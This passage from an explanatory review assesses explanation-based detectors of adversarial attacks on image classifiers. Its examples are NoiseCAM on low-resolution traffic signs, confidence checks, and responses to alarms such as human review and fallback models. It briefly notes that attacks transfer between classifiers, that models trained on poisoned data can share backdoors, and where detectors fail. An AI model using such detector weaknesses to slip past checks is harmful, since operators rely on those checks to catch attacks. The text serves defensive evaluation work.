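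Maseno and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and did not test against adaptive attackers. They recommend explanation drift only as an additional signal for deciding which inputs to escalate, and even that use would need testing on live traffic.

### Low-resolution road signs

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explainable AI for Adversarial Attack Detection*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed when it appeared in January 2026, tested an explanation-based detector for connected autonomous vehicles. The classifier, a small convolutional network, recognised 90.3% of German traffic signs in 32 × 32-pixel images.

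The detector, NoiseCAM, combines two methods related to Grad-CAM. One gives each grid of activations a single weight, and the other weights every point in the grid separately. NoiseCAM subtracts the second set of weights from the first to map activity that may come from a perturbation. It flags any image that scores above the median for images with harmless random noise, so it also flags about half of the noisy images used to set that threshold.

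In one test, NoiseCAM flagged 38% of attacked images and, according to the other reported figures, about half of the unattacked ones. The AUROC was 0.39, worse than chance. In tests with the fast gradient sign method at four strengths, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.53. NoiseCAM flagged 45% of attacked images at the weakest strength but only 32% at the strongest, even though the strongest attack fooled the classifier more often. The detector's overall accuracy was about 53%, which the abstract describes as the share of cases in which it identified attacks.

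A simple check of the classifier's confidence did much better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.83. It caught more than 90% of attacks, but the reported accuracy implies that it also flagged more than half of the unattacked images. The preprint describes the confidence check as less accurate than the explanation methods, but reports accuracies of 57% to 67% for the check and 52% to 53% for NoiseCAM.

The preprint attributes the weak results partly to low resolution. Resolution can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 images are the same size, and PASA had an AUROC of 0.87 on them against a fast gradient sign attack of similar strength. The choice of detector and the small network may matter more. Performance also varied between signs. Against the strongest attack, the AUROC was 0.73 to 0.76 for the three easiest signs, including "no passing", but about 0.35 or lower for the hardest, including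 "road work". An average across signs would hide the detector's failure on a sign that warns of danger.

### What to do with an alarm

Rejecting the input is the simplest response. It may suit a website that can ask a user to upload another photograph, but a car can't safely ignore a road sign. Automatic rejection also lets an attacker block legitimate use by deliberately setting off the detector.

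An operator can send the input to a person instead. If each alarm takes one minute, reviewing the 50,090 alarms in the first example would take 835 hours, or nearly nine hours for each real attack. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the review would take 18 hours. Explanations might not make the review faster. After interviewing security experts for *SoK*, Bhusal and colleagues concluded that existing explanation methods have very poor usability, and heatmaps often fail to help people judge a label.

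Falling back to another model keeps the system running, but the second model must not share the first one's weakness. Attacks made for one classifier often fool others, and two models trained on the same poisoned data may learn the same backdoor. False alarms also add errors if the fallback model is less accurate. If the main model is 95% accurate on clean inputs and the fallback 90%, sending 49,995 clean inputs to the fallback would cause about 2,500 extra errors to stop at most 95 attacks. A car might do better to fall back on a different source of information, such as a map of speed limits.

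Tracing the training data makes sense only after someone has confirmed that a prediction was wrong, and only if the operator has the data. Guo and colleagues point out that when an outside party trained the model, the user can act only at test time. The user can still keep the flagged input, the model version and the explanation, and ask the supplier to investigate.

The studies described in these sections tested their detectors on research datasets or in small trials, and none documents an explanation-based detector in routine service. An operator could collect some evidence of how a detector performs in service by running it silently for a few weeks, measuring the alarm rate on real inputs and planting attacks to measure the catch rate.

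Official standards do not replace such measurements. Tekeste and colleagues connect attack research to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework but note that governance frameworks give no direct technical assurance that a model is robust or safe. This evidence does not show whether NIST or Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommends explanation-based detection.
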